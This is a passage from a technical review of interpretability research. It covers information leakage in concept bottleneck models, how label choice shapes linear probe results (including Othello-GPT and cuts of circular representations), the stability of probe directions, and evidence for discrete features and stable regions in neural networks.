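*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The main reason is that concept sets will be incomplete, because nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need, and labelling them all would be expensive. If the input X contains information about the answer Y that the concepts C lack, a model restricted to C must be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, so the model needs some other way to use the missing information.

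He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that each concept's representation has a part that changes when someone intervenes on the concept, and a remainder, and let R stand for all the remainders together. Sufficiency requires R to supply what the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localisation requires that a concept's contribution to the answer be in the part that an intervention changes. A user can then correct the concept without destroying the extra information.

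To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the error on the answer when every concept is set to its true label. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions. He can't directly optimise one of these assumptions, localisation, but he expects it to emerge because reading the true label where the intervention puts it should be simpler for a network than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

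His main experiment kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. One model, trained with the extra term, had 500 unlabelled activations alongside the 22 concept scores. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without those activations. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, and the model with the unlabelled activations still improved when given the true concept labels. Without the extra term, several leaky models hardly responded to these corrections or got worse.

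Incompleteness may not account for the whole 26-point gap. Parisini and colleagues also used a 22-concept version of CUB, from Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier work, and found that a classifier given the true concept labels reached 83.6%. If the two selections are similar, much of the independent model's shortfall comes from mispredicting the 22 concepts, some of which aren't visible in the photograph. Better concept predictions would then narrow the gap without leakage.

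Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two final predictors weigh their inputs. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent CBMs with different seeds shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independent one. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts much as the independent one does. But 500 small weights can add up to a large influence, and a weight's influence also depends on the size of the activation it multiplies. A fairer test would measure how much of each species' final score comes from the 22 concepts.

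Both sides agree that incomplete concept sets encourage leakage. After removing concepts, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model. The two sides disagree about whether responding well to interventions shows that a model uses its concepts properly. Espinosa Zarlenga holds that it does. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score, can respond well to interventions while leaking heavily. They also cite earlier work in which such a model kept nearly the same accuracy on CUB after losing 90% of its concepts. If a model can do without the concepts in an explanation, responding correctly to an intervention doesn't make that explanation a good account of how the model usually reasons.

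Keeping the extra information separate avoids part of this dispute. Havasi and colleagues had already proposed a side channel of 100 unnamed yes-or-no units, which a user can leave out when an answer must rest on the named concepts alone. Interventions remained effective with the side channel in place. With separate units, the user can at least see that the named concepts are only part of the explanation, which is not apparent when the extra information is hidden inside the score for "red belly".

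### Binary and continuous bottlenecks in AnyBottle

In *AnyBottle* (2026), Stammer, Rao and colleagues build a bottleneck without concept labels. They start with the 8,192 latents of an SAE and a conventional classifier, called the teacher, and add the latents that best explain the teacher's outputs one at a time. They ran this selection on six image datasets (not including CUB), once with graded latent strengths and once with each latent reduced to present or absent. Accuracy here is the difference from the teacher, in percentage points:

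| Dataset | Concepts, binary | Concepts, continuous | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

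The continuous version used fewer concepts on every dataset, though on Machines-15, Mixed-20 and ISIC-7 the difference was within the variation between seeds. On the other three, the binary version used two to three times as many. The binary version was more accurate only on the dog breeds, where it used 89 concepts and the continuous version used 37.

Reducing a latent to yes or no therefore causes a measurable loss, which the model can often make up for with more latents. But the experiment can't show what information the discarded strengths contained. They could have recorded how pointed an ear was, which a user would want to know, or helped identify the breed in a way unrelated to the latent's name. Stammer and colleagues note that using a single non-negative number limits how much information can leak, and that discrete values can reduce leakage further. They don't measure leakage, and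 CTL couldn't be applied directly because an SAE latent has no true label to compare with.

### Units that training imposes

A concept bottleneck model's accuracy on its concepts is evidence of how well it learned what it was trained to predict. The designer adds an output for "red belly" and penalises the model when that output doesn't match the labels. High accuracy on that output doesn't show that a network trained only to name species would represent belly colour separately, or at all.

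One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows how easily training can create such units. He picked 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a network with no concept loss. During training, he set these neurons to the true concept labels and penalised wrong answers. After training, the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. He had chosen which neuron went with which concept, so nothing about the birds determined the pairing. To find out whether an ordinary network represents a concept, researchers need to examine one that was never trained on that concept. They can use a linear probe, for instance, though its result also depends on the chosen labels.

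A unit assigned to a concept doesn't always track that concept, either. Saralajew and colleagues found that a concept embedding model's scores barely changed when they covered the relevant part of the bird. In their own model, each score came from a small patch of the photograph, so they could see which part it depended on. After training on the voted labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the bird's head.

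## Linear probes on a model that plays Othello: the effect of the chosen labels

The best-known example of how labels affect a linear probe's result comes from a network that plays Othello. Researchers probed it with two sets of labels for the same board and drew opposite conclusions about whether it represented the board linearly.

### Probing for black and white discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had to predict the next move from the list of squares already played, without the rules or a view of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01%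 of the time, down from 93% before training.

The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation seemed nonlinear "in an essential way".

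They also used the nonlinear probe to edit the model's representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model's moves therefore depended on some of the information that the probe decoded.

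### Mine and yours

Nanda's first clue to a simpler description, recounted in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, was that some neurons fired on every other move. One responded to white on D1 with black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. Since the players alternate, in both patterns the player about to move holds E2 and the opponent holds D1. Linear probes that Nanda trained on odd moves alone were almost perfect on those moves, and they worked reasonably well on even moves once he reversed their answers.

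Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty. These are the accuracies at each probe's best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

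Editing also became simpler, because adding the probe's direction to the activations at each layer could change a disc's colour. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no edit.

A little algebra explains why the first labels failed. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

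c = p × m.

If the model represents m as a direction, c equals m on half the moves and −m on the other half, so c can't be predicted from m alone. Giving a linear probe p as well doesn't help, because the probe would have to multiply p and m, which only a nonlinear probe can do. The linear probe can still identify empty squares, which make up about 47% of the board on average over a whole game. Identifying all of those and guessing the colour of the rest would give an accuracy of about 73%, close to the 75% in the table.

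Each square of an Othello board is black, white or empty, so neither set of labels divided a continuum into categories. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set into the other, but only "mine, yours, empty" matched directions in the model's activations.

Later work supports the relabelling. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that edits along the linear directions at certain layers, about halfway through the network, changed the model's moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that the same labels work for models trained on several variants of the game at once.

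In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of each probe's score requires the model to track which discs changed colour. Garg predicted the board from a summary that recorded who placed each disc but ignored later colour changes. These predictions set a floor of 80% for black and white and 81% for mine and yours. The linear black-and-white probe scored only 74%, so it gives no evidence that the model tracks colour changes. The linear mine-and-yours probe scored 99%, which is 92% of the way from its floor to a perfect score.

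*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier findings as showing that the model first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found, however, that late in the game the model often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may then use shortcuts that need only part of the board, although editing the board representation still worked in these positions.

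### Cutting a circle in half

In Othello, low accuracy revealed that the labels were wrong. With a graded property, arbitrary labels can score perfectly.

Spread points evenly round a circle, so that x = (cos θ, sin θ). Pick any starting angle φ, label the half of the circle from φ to φ + 180° as 1, and label the other half 0. The probe w = (−sin φ, cos φ) then gives

w·x = sin(θ − φ),

which is positive on exactly the half labelled 1. The accuracy is 100% for every φ, and the probe's direction rotates with the cut. If two researchers make cuts at right angles to each other, their labels agree on only half the points, which is no more than chance. Their probes are perpendicular, and both are perfect.

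A straight line can separate any single arc of the circle from the rest, whether the arc covers 10 degrees or 300. Accuracy falls if the points labelled 1 are in several separate arcs. If the labels alternate from one quarter to the next, for example, no linear probe can exceed 75%. High accuracy therefore shows that the points labelled 1 lie together, but it can't show that the network has a boundary where the labels do. Some language models arrange the months in a circle, and in such a model a probe for "April to September" and one for "July to December" could both be perfectly accurate. To argue that the model itself divides the year at one of these boundaries, a researcher would need other evidence, such as a gap in the activations or an abrupt change in the output at that point.

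A continuous target solves this only if it has the same shape as the representation. A probe that predicts both cos θ and sin θ explains all the variance, and a researcher can compute the direction for any cut from its two outputs. A probe that predicts the angle as a single number from 0 to 360 can explain at most 6/π² of the variance, or 61%, because the target jumps from 360 back to 0 at a point where the activations change smoothly. The probe's direction also depends on which angle the researcher labels 0. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 causes the same problem, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but their labels are 11 apart.

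### Splitting a line at the median

Thresholds do less damage when a property varies along a straight line. Suppose that t measures how positive a review is, that s is the output of a probe, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Scale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A median split replaces t with sign(t), which is 1 for the more positive half of the reviews and −1 for the rest. Since s equals rt plus noise that is independent of t,

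correlation of s with sign(t) = r × (average of |t|) = r√(2/π) ≈ 0.80r.

The variance explained falls to 2/π, or 64%, of its former value. With r = 0.9, it drops from 81% to 52%, although the network hasn't changed. Uneven splits lose more; for example, labelling only the top 10% of reviews as positive multiplies the correlation by 0.58.

However, if the activations and t are jointly normal, a threshold shrinks the covariance between t and every coordinate of the activations by the same factor. With enough data, the best linear probe therefore points the same way wherever the threshold lies. The threshold does make the estimate of this direction less precise, so the researcher needs more examples to find it. If the variable lies on a circle instead of a line, the threshold determines which direction the probe finds.

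Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. With r = 0.9, the probe puts 86% of reviews on the correct side of the median. The mistakes are concentrated near the median, where reviews with different labels hardly differ.

### Probes for place and time

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark used regression probes, which need no threshold, to read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from the activations of Llama-2 models. Garg compared the probes' scores with a baseline that used only the spelling of the names. Spelling alone explained 61% of the variance in coordinates for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The probes explained 63% to 77% of the remaining variance, so the models seem to represent location well beyond what can be predicted from spelling.

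The result was different within New York City, where spelling explained 33% of the variance, perhaps because many names include a borough or a street number. The probes explained 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. These scores don't show that either model has a map of the city. A yes-or-no label such as "northern hemisphere" couldn't have tested location at this scale.

The probes recovered at least 75% of what spelling left unexplained in the release dates of songs, films and books. But for the dates of news headlines, the larger model's probe recovered about half and the smaller model's about a fifth.

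Regression probes also allow a fair comparison between linear and nonlinear readouts of a graded quantity. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) made 48 such comparisons for state transitions in a model that controls robots, and the nonlinear probes never explained significantly more variance than the linear ones.

Other researchers still sort graded properties, such as age, into classes. Garg re-examined a set of probes that read a user's age group from Llama-2-Chat with 98% accuracy. A classifier that counts words and letter sequences in the conversation also reaches 98%. The conversations came from language models playing users of a given age, so the text contained many clues to age. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the chat model computes its own estimate of age.

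### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, the network shouldn't represent them, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

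They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected its accuracy on the real task.

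Such results support the use of linear probes, but the Othello case shows the risk of using only them. With the original labels, only the nonlinear probe could recover the board state, and its success gave Nanda a reason to look for better labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for learning random labels. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself.

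The control also has to suit the data. For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values and measures how much lower the probe's error is with the real values. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies a property that depends partly on position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Its control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

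None of these controls would reveal that the cut can be rotated without changing the probe's accuracy. If each point on the circle gets a random label, a linear probe scores about 50%, so its selectivity is about 50 points whichever cut the researcher chose. With only a few distinct items, random labels may also be too easy to fit. If seven days lie evenly round a circle, a straight line can reproduce 44 of the 128 possible ways to label them yes or no, and a probe working in six or more dimensions can usually reproduce all 128. For a graded property, comparing the chosen cut with other cuts is more useful, because if accuracy stays the same when the boundary moves, the score doesn't support that boundary over the others.

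### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a selective probe may read information that has no effect on the output. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of transformer on four versions of Othello. In one version, discs never change colour, so every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern and a disc's square determines its colour. Linear probes read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network.

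But in the version without colour changes, no edit to the board worked. The team scored edits from −1, if the predicted moves still matched the old board, to +1, if they matched the new one. Edits with a linear probe scored +0.82 in standard Othello and −0.95 in this version. Here, moves can be predicted from which squares are occupied, so the model doesn't need to represent colour as a separate property.

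But an edit can fail even when the model can use the information. In Rayworld, another environment from the same study, a transformer predicts the brightness that a row of rays will record as two discs move through continuous positions. Linear probes explained 85% to 91% of the variance in the discs' positions and speeds, but edits along the probes' directions failed. The team then trained a separate network to convert positions into activations. When they inserted these activations into the model, its predictions changed to match the new positions.

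Discrete labels made the probes better at steering the model in this continuous world. Brodjian and colleagues replaced the exact positions with bins based on which rays a disc covers. With five rays, the score for edits rose from +0.14 to +0.51 with the linear probe and from −0.10 to +0.60 with a nonlinear probe. Some of the gain may come from having fewer values to predict, since evenly spaced bins also helped in a test with eight rays. But the ray-based bins helped most, probably because the model has to predict what the rays record and may never compute an exact position. A discrete description can therefore fit a model better than a continuous one, even when the world is continuous.

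### Why a probe's direction varies

For fixed data and labels, the random seed matters much less to a linear probe than to an SAE. Regularised logistic regression, a common way to train a probe for a yes-or-no label, minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·x_i + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where y_i is 1 or −1 and λ is positive. The first part is convex, which means that halfway between two candidate solutions its value is no higher than the average of their values. The penalty is strictly convex in w, so halfway between two different directions it is lower than the average. If two different values of w were equally good, the point halfway between them would be better than both, so only one can be best. Every run that finishes therefore finds the same w. Without the penalty there may be no best solution. On the divided circle, for example, doubling a w that separates the two halves always reduces the loss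 further.

Brodjian and colleagues refitted linear probes on several of their models with six to ten seeds, which also changed the held-out data. The share of baseline error that the probes removed varied by at most 0.0007.

The choice of examples can matter far more. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as striped images, from random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the concept examples fixed and repeatedly drew new sets of N random examples. The total variance of the CAV's coordinates fell roughly as 1/N in models for images, text, tables, and images paired with text. They also proved this rate for logistic regression under fairly mild conditions.

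Researchers often lose part of this gain by summarising a CAV with its TCAV score, the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. Each input counts as a yes or a no, however small the effect. Inputs with an effect close to zero can switch between yes and no when the CAV changes slightly, and in most settings the variance of the score stopped falling as N grew. The variance of the effect size on a single input kept falling at the 1/N rate. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging TCAV scores over several runs.

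A direction depends on what the researcher contrasts the concept with, and adding more random examples doesn't remove that dependence. Suppose the concept is a short arc centred on 0 degrees of a circle. Subtracting the whole circle's mean from the arc's mean gives a direction of 0 degrees, while subtracting the mean of an equal arc centred on 60 degrees gives −60 degrees. Both directions are exactly reproducible. Changing the concept examples can have a similar effect. Earlier work that Wenkmann and Garreau cite found that CAVs for one concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets.

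Small samples add noise that accuracy may not reveal. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains each probe on 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions and warns that its direction could be noisy even if its accuracy is robust. For example, if each class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of these dimensions and the class means are 6 apart, the difference between the means of 32 examples from each class has a cosine similarity of only about 0.47 with the true direction. It can still classify 92% of new examples correctly. Two such probes from separate samples would have a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with each other.

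To detect this, the same study resamples its training pairs 200 times, retrains the probe each time, and calls a direction stable if its average cosine similarity with the original exceeds 0.8. This standard is more lenient than it looks, because the resamples share the original sample's noise. If the class means in the example were 10 apart, the resampled directions would have an average similarity of about 0.8 with the original, but two probes trained on separate samples would have a similarity of only 0.44 with each other.

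Checking that a probe's direction is stable under resampling also doesn't test the choice of labels. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) found a median similarity close to 1 for nearly all the chemical properties it probed, but cautions that a stable direction can still reflect a confound. With a large enough sample, the probe for any cut of the circle would be stable.

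## A 3D shape model whose features switch on and off

A linear probe can be perfectly accurate wherever a researcher divides a circle, so its accuracy doesn't show that a boundary is the network's own. Two signs together would indicate that a unit is discrete in the model. First, its activations should fall into separate groups, with few values in between, even when the inputs vary gradually. Second, if a researcher moves an activation smoothly from one group to another, the output should barely change, then change abruptly, then barely change again. Either sign alone can mislead. Gaps in the inputs can create groups, as three noise levels might have done in the radio receiver, and an output with only two possible values can make any response look abrupt.

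Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that a network for 3D shapes has features that switch abruptly between "on" and "off", much like water suddenly freezing.

### From a 3D object to 512 latents

The network is Dora-VAE, which compresses a 3D shape and rebuilds it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 objects (*Dora*, 2024). The encoder samples points on the object's surface, including extra points along sharp edges, and turns a selection of them into vectors of 64 numbers. The decoder takes these vectors and any location in space, and predicts the location's occupancy, meaning whether it is inside or outside the object.

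Miao and colleagues encoded 53,000 objects with 4,096 vectors each, or 217 million in total. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents on these vectors, allowing an average of eight active latents per vector. Since each vector belongs to a known point on the object's surface, they could show where a latent was active by colouring the points.

Most latents tracked position along a single axis. Some were active in one band of the object, others in several evenly spaced stripes. This surprised the team because the points are spread fairly evenly through space, and three graded latents could in principle record all three coordinates. Instead, a latent seemed to indicate only that a point lay within certain regions.

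### Removing a latent in small steps

To test whether the latents really were on or off, the team removed them gradually. For latent j, they changed every vector x of an object to

x − t z_j v_j,

where z_j is the latent's strength on that vector, v_j is its direction, and t rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they decoded the vectors and measured the mean squared error of the rebuilt object. They did this for 16 latents per object, or 848,000 removals in all. They then rescaled each error curve to run from 0 to 1, and called the value of t at which it reached 0.5 the transition point.

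The curves were roughly S-shaped, with most of the change in a short interval. The more a removal increased the error, the more step-like its curve was. In one example, removing a latent that was active mainly at one end of the z-axis made shapes disappear from one place and reappear in another without sliding between them. In another, replacing one positional latent with another raised a cobblestone path to a new height without changing its form.

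Miao and colleagues explain these results by how training adjusts an activation made of strengths and directions. For a parameter θ of the encoder,

∂x/∂θ = Σ (∂z_j/∂θ · v_j + z_j · ∂v_j/∂θ).

The second term is proportional to z_j, so the inputs that change a direction most are those on which it is already strong. The paper suggests that this makes each feature specialise in one region, which would explain the preference for bands and stripes. The first term changes the strengths, and its effect is greatest where the error changes fastest. Training should therefore push "on" and "off" values away from the transition point, leaving it near the middle. This fits the removals with large effects, whose transition points clustered around 0.5.

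The transition points for removals with small effects formed two clusters, one early and one late, though each latent usually showed only one cluster. The team speculate that the network protects important features by shifting interference (the overlap between features that aren't perpendicular) onto unimportant ones, which moves their transition points.

The argument about specialisation seems too broad, because it would apply to any network that stores features as directions with varying strengths, including the language models in which steering moves smoothly through days and years.

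### Measurements on the SAE and on the decoder

The SAE's sparsity rule could explain some of the switching, but not all of it.

| Measurement | Made on | Contribution of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bands and stripes | The SAE's strengths | The strengths, including all the zeros |
| Error curves and transition points | The decoder's output | The direction and total size of each change |
| Shapes that disappear and reappear | The decoder's output | The direction and total size of each change |
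| Similarity between dictionaries | The SAE's directions | The directions themselves |

BatchTopK sets all but the largest strengths to zero, so it creates a border between "on" and "off" even if the underlying values vary smoothly. Tiling would produce bands along an axis. The stripes may have an even simpler source in the positional encoding through which Dora-VAE receives its points, since such encodings usually consist of sine and cosine waves of the coordinates. A latent that depends on one such wave and is active only above a threshold will produce evenly spaced stripes, even though the wave is smooth.

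The sparsity rule can't produce the S-shaped curves in this way, because the team computed each strength once and then scaled it down smoothly, without running the SAE again. They also subtracted from the original vectors, so the SAE's reconstruction errors didn't enter the decoder.

However, squared error can produce an S-shaped curve from smooth movement. Suppose that removing a latent slides a soft-edged bump, with the profile exp(−s²/2σ²) at distance s from its centre, along a line at constant speed. After it has moved a distance d, the squared error is proportional to

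1 − exp(−d²/4σ²).

If the bump moves 4σ in total, the first tenth of the movement accounts for 4% of the final error, the steepest tenth for 17% and the last tenth for 2%. The transition point is at 0.41, even though nothing has switched. It is at 0.51 for a movement of 3σ, near 0.7 for very short movements, and close to 0 for small parts that travel far. The last two cases can both have small effects on the total error, so simple geometry might also produce the two clusters.

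The shapes that reappear elsewhere are better evidence of switching, because a shape that moved continuously would pass through the positions in between. But these are selected examples, and drawing a surface generally requires a cutoff on the predicted occupancy, so a region could fill in gradually and become visible only once its predicted occupancy crosses the cutoff. Dora-VAE's design also favours a flat start to the curves, because the encoder adds random noise to each vector and a decoder trained on noisy vectors should learn to ignore small changes.

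Miao and colleagues checked whether errors in the SAE's strengths could have moved the transition points. The logarithm of a removal's total effect accounted for about 19% of the variation in its transition point, compared with 4% to 6% for the latent's average strength and about 2% for how often it was active. This makes two possible sources of error less likely, but it doesn't test whether the curves themselves reflect switching. They don't report the most useful control for that, which would be to remove equally long pieces along random directions.

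They trained SAEs with 256, 512 and 1,024 latents and with 4, 8 and 16 active at a time. For each setting, they trained ten SAEs on different subsets of the data and aligned them in pairs. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.42 with 256 latents to about 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. They attribute the decline to larger dictionaries having more ways to tile positions.

Chance alone gives almost the same figures. If two dictionaries each contain n unrelated directions in 64 dimensions, rotating one onto the other as well as possible, without first matching their latents, gives an average similarity of about

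(8/3π) √(64/n).

The score is 0.42 for 256 latents, 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. The comparison may have rotated dictionaries whose latents were in arbitrary order, so we can't tell from the scores whether any latent recurs. The study reports no test that varies only the random seed, and all 848,000 removals used a single SAE.

The study also leaves the first sign of discreteness largely untested, because it doesn't show how the values are distributed before BatchTopK sets most of them to zero. This is easy to check with a 3D model, since a researcher could move a small object across the space in tiny steps and record the SAE's values before the cutoff. Gaps in those values would suggest separate states, while an unbroken curve would suggest that the SAE created the borders.

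### Stable regions in language models

Evidence from language models avoids some of these problems because it needs no dictionary. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as prompts ending "the street was very" and "the street was in". They replaced the first prompt's activation after the first layer with points along the straight line to the second prompt's activation, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

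For such pairs, the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The team called the flat parts stable regions. They measured plain rather than squared distance, so a constant rate of change would have given a straight line. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. The models therefore seem to have learned the stable regions.

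Not every pair of prompts had a border between them. The output of a small Qwen2 model changed almost linearly between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Prompts that differ only in the day may likewise share a region, so stable regions are compatible with smooth steering between days.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control, of a kind missing from the k-means test on Pythia. They compared real activations from three language models with synthetic Gaussian points that had the same mean and covariance. They rotated one activation towards another at constant length and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The speed typically rose to a peak between two real activations, separating two slow regions, or basins, but usually didn't between two synthetic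 ones. The height of the peak alone distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher.

These basins also helped with steering. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On text unlike the data used for tuning, the model's top prediction was a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest gain is evidence that the basins matter to the output.

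If most random pairs of activations have a barrier between them, the model may have an enormous number of basins rather than a short list of units. A plane chosen to separate English, Chinese and Greek shows three basins, one for each language, but a different plane could show other divisions. The borders can be real even though the researcher's choice of plane determines which ones appear. Finlayson and colleagues also expect a more complex picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a manifold.

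### Whether the regions favour particular directions

A stable region could be equally sensitive in every direction, or it could be especially sensitive to changes in certain features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, until the change in a late layer crossed a threshold. Let a and b be the amounts of each direction needed in a mixture, and a₀ and b₀ the amounts needed for each direction alone. They fitted

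(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1.

If p is 2, the model responds to the overall size of the push, after allowing for each direction's sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, mixtures need a larger push than pure directions do. In Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for directions that contrasted concepts such as male and female, and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions, differences between random activations, and the directions of greatest variance. The contrast result also held in five other models. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings, so the flat regions may depend on the version or the method.)

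The preference is real but small. With p = 2.42, an even mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than a pure direction does, compared with 41% if each direction had its own independent threshold. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from them. The effect in language models could therefore be stronger than measured if the candidate directions are imperfect.

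SAE latents also don't seem to capture everything the regions depend on. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from latents did not have the same flat regions around them as real activations.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that flat regions can have a continuous explanation. Real activations might lie on a smooth curve, with later layers pulling stray activations back to it. Small pushes away from the curve would then have little effect, while movement along it could change the output gradually. A test for discrete states therefore has to move activations along the path that real inputs follow, not just in a straight line between two activations.

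The flat regions also become more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves when they intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1. A network could store a graded quantity in one layer and turn it into a choice only in later layers.

Some representations combine a scale with a boundary. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between number representations in six models. A continuous logarithmic scale with extra separation at 10 and 100 fitted these distances better than the scale alone. The number of digits changes at 10 and 100, and there was no extra separation between "hot" and "cold" temperatures, so the effect seems to come from how numbers are written. Labelling numbers as one-digit or two-digit would capture the gap at 10 but lose the distance between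 11 and 98.
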